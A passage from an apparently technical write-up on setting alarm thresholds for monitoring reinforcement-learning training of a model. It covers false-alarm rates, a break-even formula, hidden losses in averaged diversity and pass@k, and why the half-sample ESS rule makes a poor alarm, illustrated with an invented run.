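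An alarm line should reflect how much a measure varies when the model has not changed. The developer can estimate this by repeatedly splitting the stored base-model answers into random halves and comparing the halves. Suppose the developer checks five measures after each of five rounds. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in the run is 72%. A 1% chance per check reduces it to 22%. The true figure will usually be lower because the measures tend to move together.

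This calibration covers only sampling noise, and two healthy training runs can differ by much more than two samples from one model do. A team that has completed several runs should use the differences between them to widen its alarm lines, particularly for measures such as token entropy that tend to fall in successful runs.

The right false-alarm rate also depends on what the team does when an alarm goes off. *RESCUE* (2026) examines monitors that interrupt a robot when it seems likely to fail. One monitor caught 87.9% of failures, with a nominal false-alarm rate of 5% and an actual rate of 7.25%. Interrupting the robot would have been worthwhile only if the false-alarm rate had been below 1.01%.

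A similar calculation for a training loop is

break-even false-alarm rate = p · d · S / [(1 − p) · C]

where p is the share of rounds that go wrong, d the share of those that the alarm detects, S the saving from each detection, and C the cost of each false alarm. Suppose that 10% of rounds go wrong, the alarm catches 80% of them, and each detection saves one round of work. If the team responds to every alarm by discarding a round, false alarms must occur in fewer than 8.9% of healthy rounds. If it first repeats the measurement, at 6% of the cost of a round, it can afford this check even if every healthy round triggers an alarm. That is why the procedure begins with another measurement and leaves rollback until later.

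### Losses hidden by averages

An average heterozygosity of 0.38 could mean that every problem has lost half of its diversity, or that half of the problems have kept all of it and the rest have only one method left. The second case may be more urgent, and a developer would see it only by recording how many problems have a single method.

Average pass@k has the same weakness. In the invented run, pass@32 fell from 86% to 81%, a net loss of ten problems out of 200. The model may have lost the ability to solve 16 problems and gained the ability to solve six others. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 5% of the time, so the total alone is weak evidence of a real decline. But if 12 of the 16 lost problems are in geometry, the developer should sample more answers to geometry problems before the next round.

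Checking every problem separately produces false alarms. Tracking 200 problems over five rounds takes 1,000 checks. Even with the alarm threshold set three standard deviations from the usual value, one or two would trigger by chance if the measure followed a bell curve, and diversity estimates from eight answers follow one much less closely. It is safer to use individual results to decide where to sample more, and to require a repeated loss before acting.

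The measurement of methods also excludes 80 of the 200 held-out problems because they have too few correct answers. These are mostly the hardest problems, where a rare method may matter most. The developer should report pass@k separately for these problems.

### Why half the sample size is the wrong alarm

Even in SMC, resampling when ESS falls below half the number of particles is only a convention. *A practical example for the non-linear Bayesian filtering of model parameters* (2018) reports that the best threshold depends heavily on the problem and that some users resample at every step. The theory in *On adaptive resampling strategies for sequential Monte Carlo methods* (2012) leaves the choice of threshold to the user.

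The rule makes sense in SMC because it triggers a specific action that evens out the weights. A training loop already selects answers every round, so crossing the threshold does not show what the developer should do next. Under best-of-n, whether the threshold is crossed depends mainly on n, as the comparison of best-of-3 and best-of-4 showed.

Some RL systems adjust training continuously instead of using a fixed cut-off. *Stable Asynchrony* describes runs in which older versions of a model generate the training answers. In these runs, ESS, calculated from the probability ratios between the current and older versions, fell before training collapsed. The proposed remedy is to measure the normal ESS ratio when the two versions match, then multiply the learning rate by √(current ratio / normal ratio). If the ratio falls from a normal value of 0.9 to 0.4, the learning rate drops by a third. Smola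 (2026), in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*, also adjusts training according to the ESS of each batch. Both approaches address unreliable updates from mismatched models, so neither provides a threshold for the loss of solution methods.

In the invented run, the N/2 rule would trigger warnings at the wrong time. With 16 answers per problem, the threshold is 8. Average ESS is below 8 for the base model and after round one, when the model still uses nearly all its methods. It rises above 8 after round two, just as held-out diversity begins to fall, and stays there for the rest of the run.
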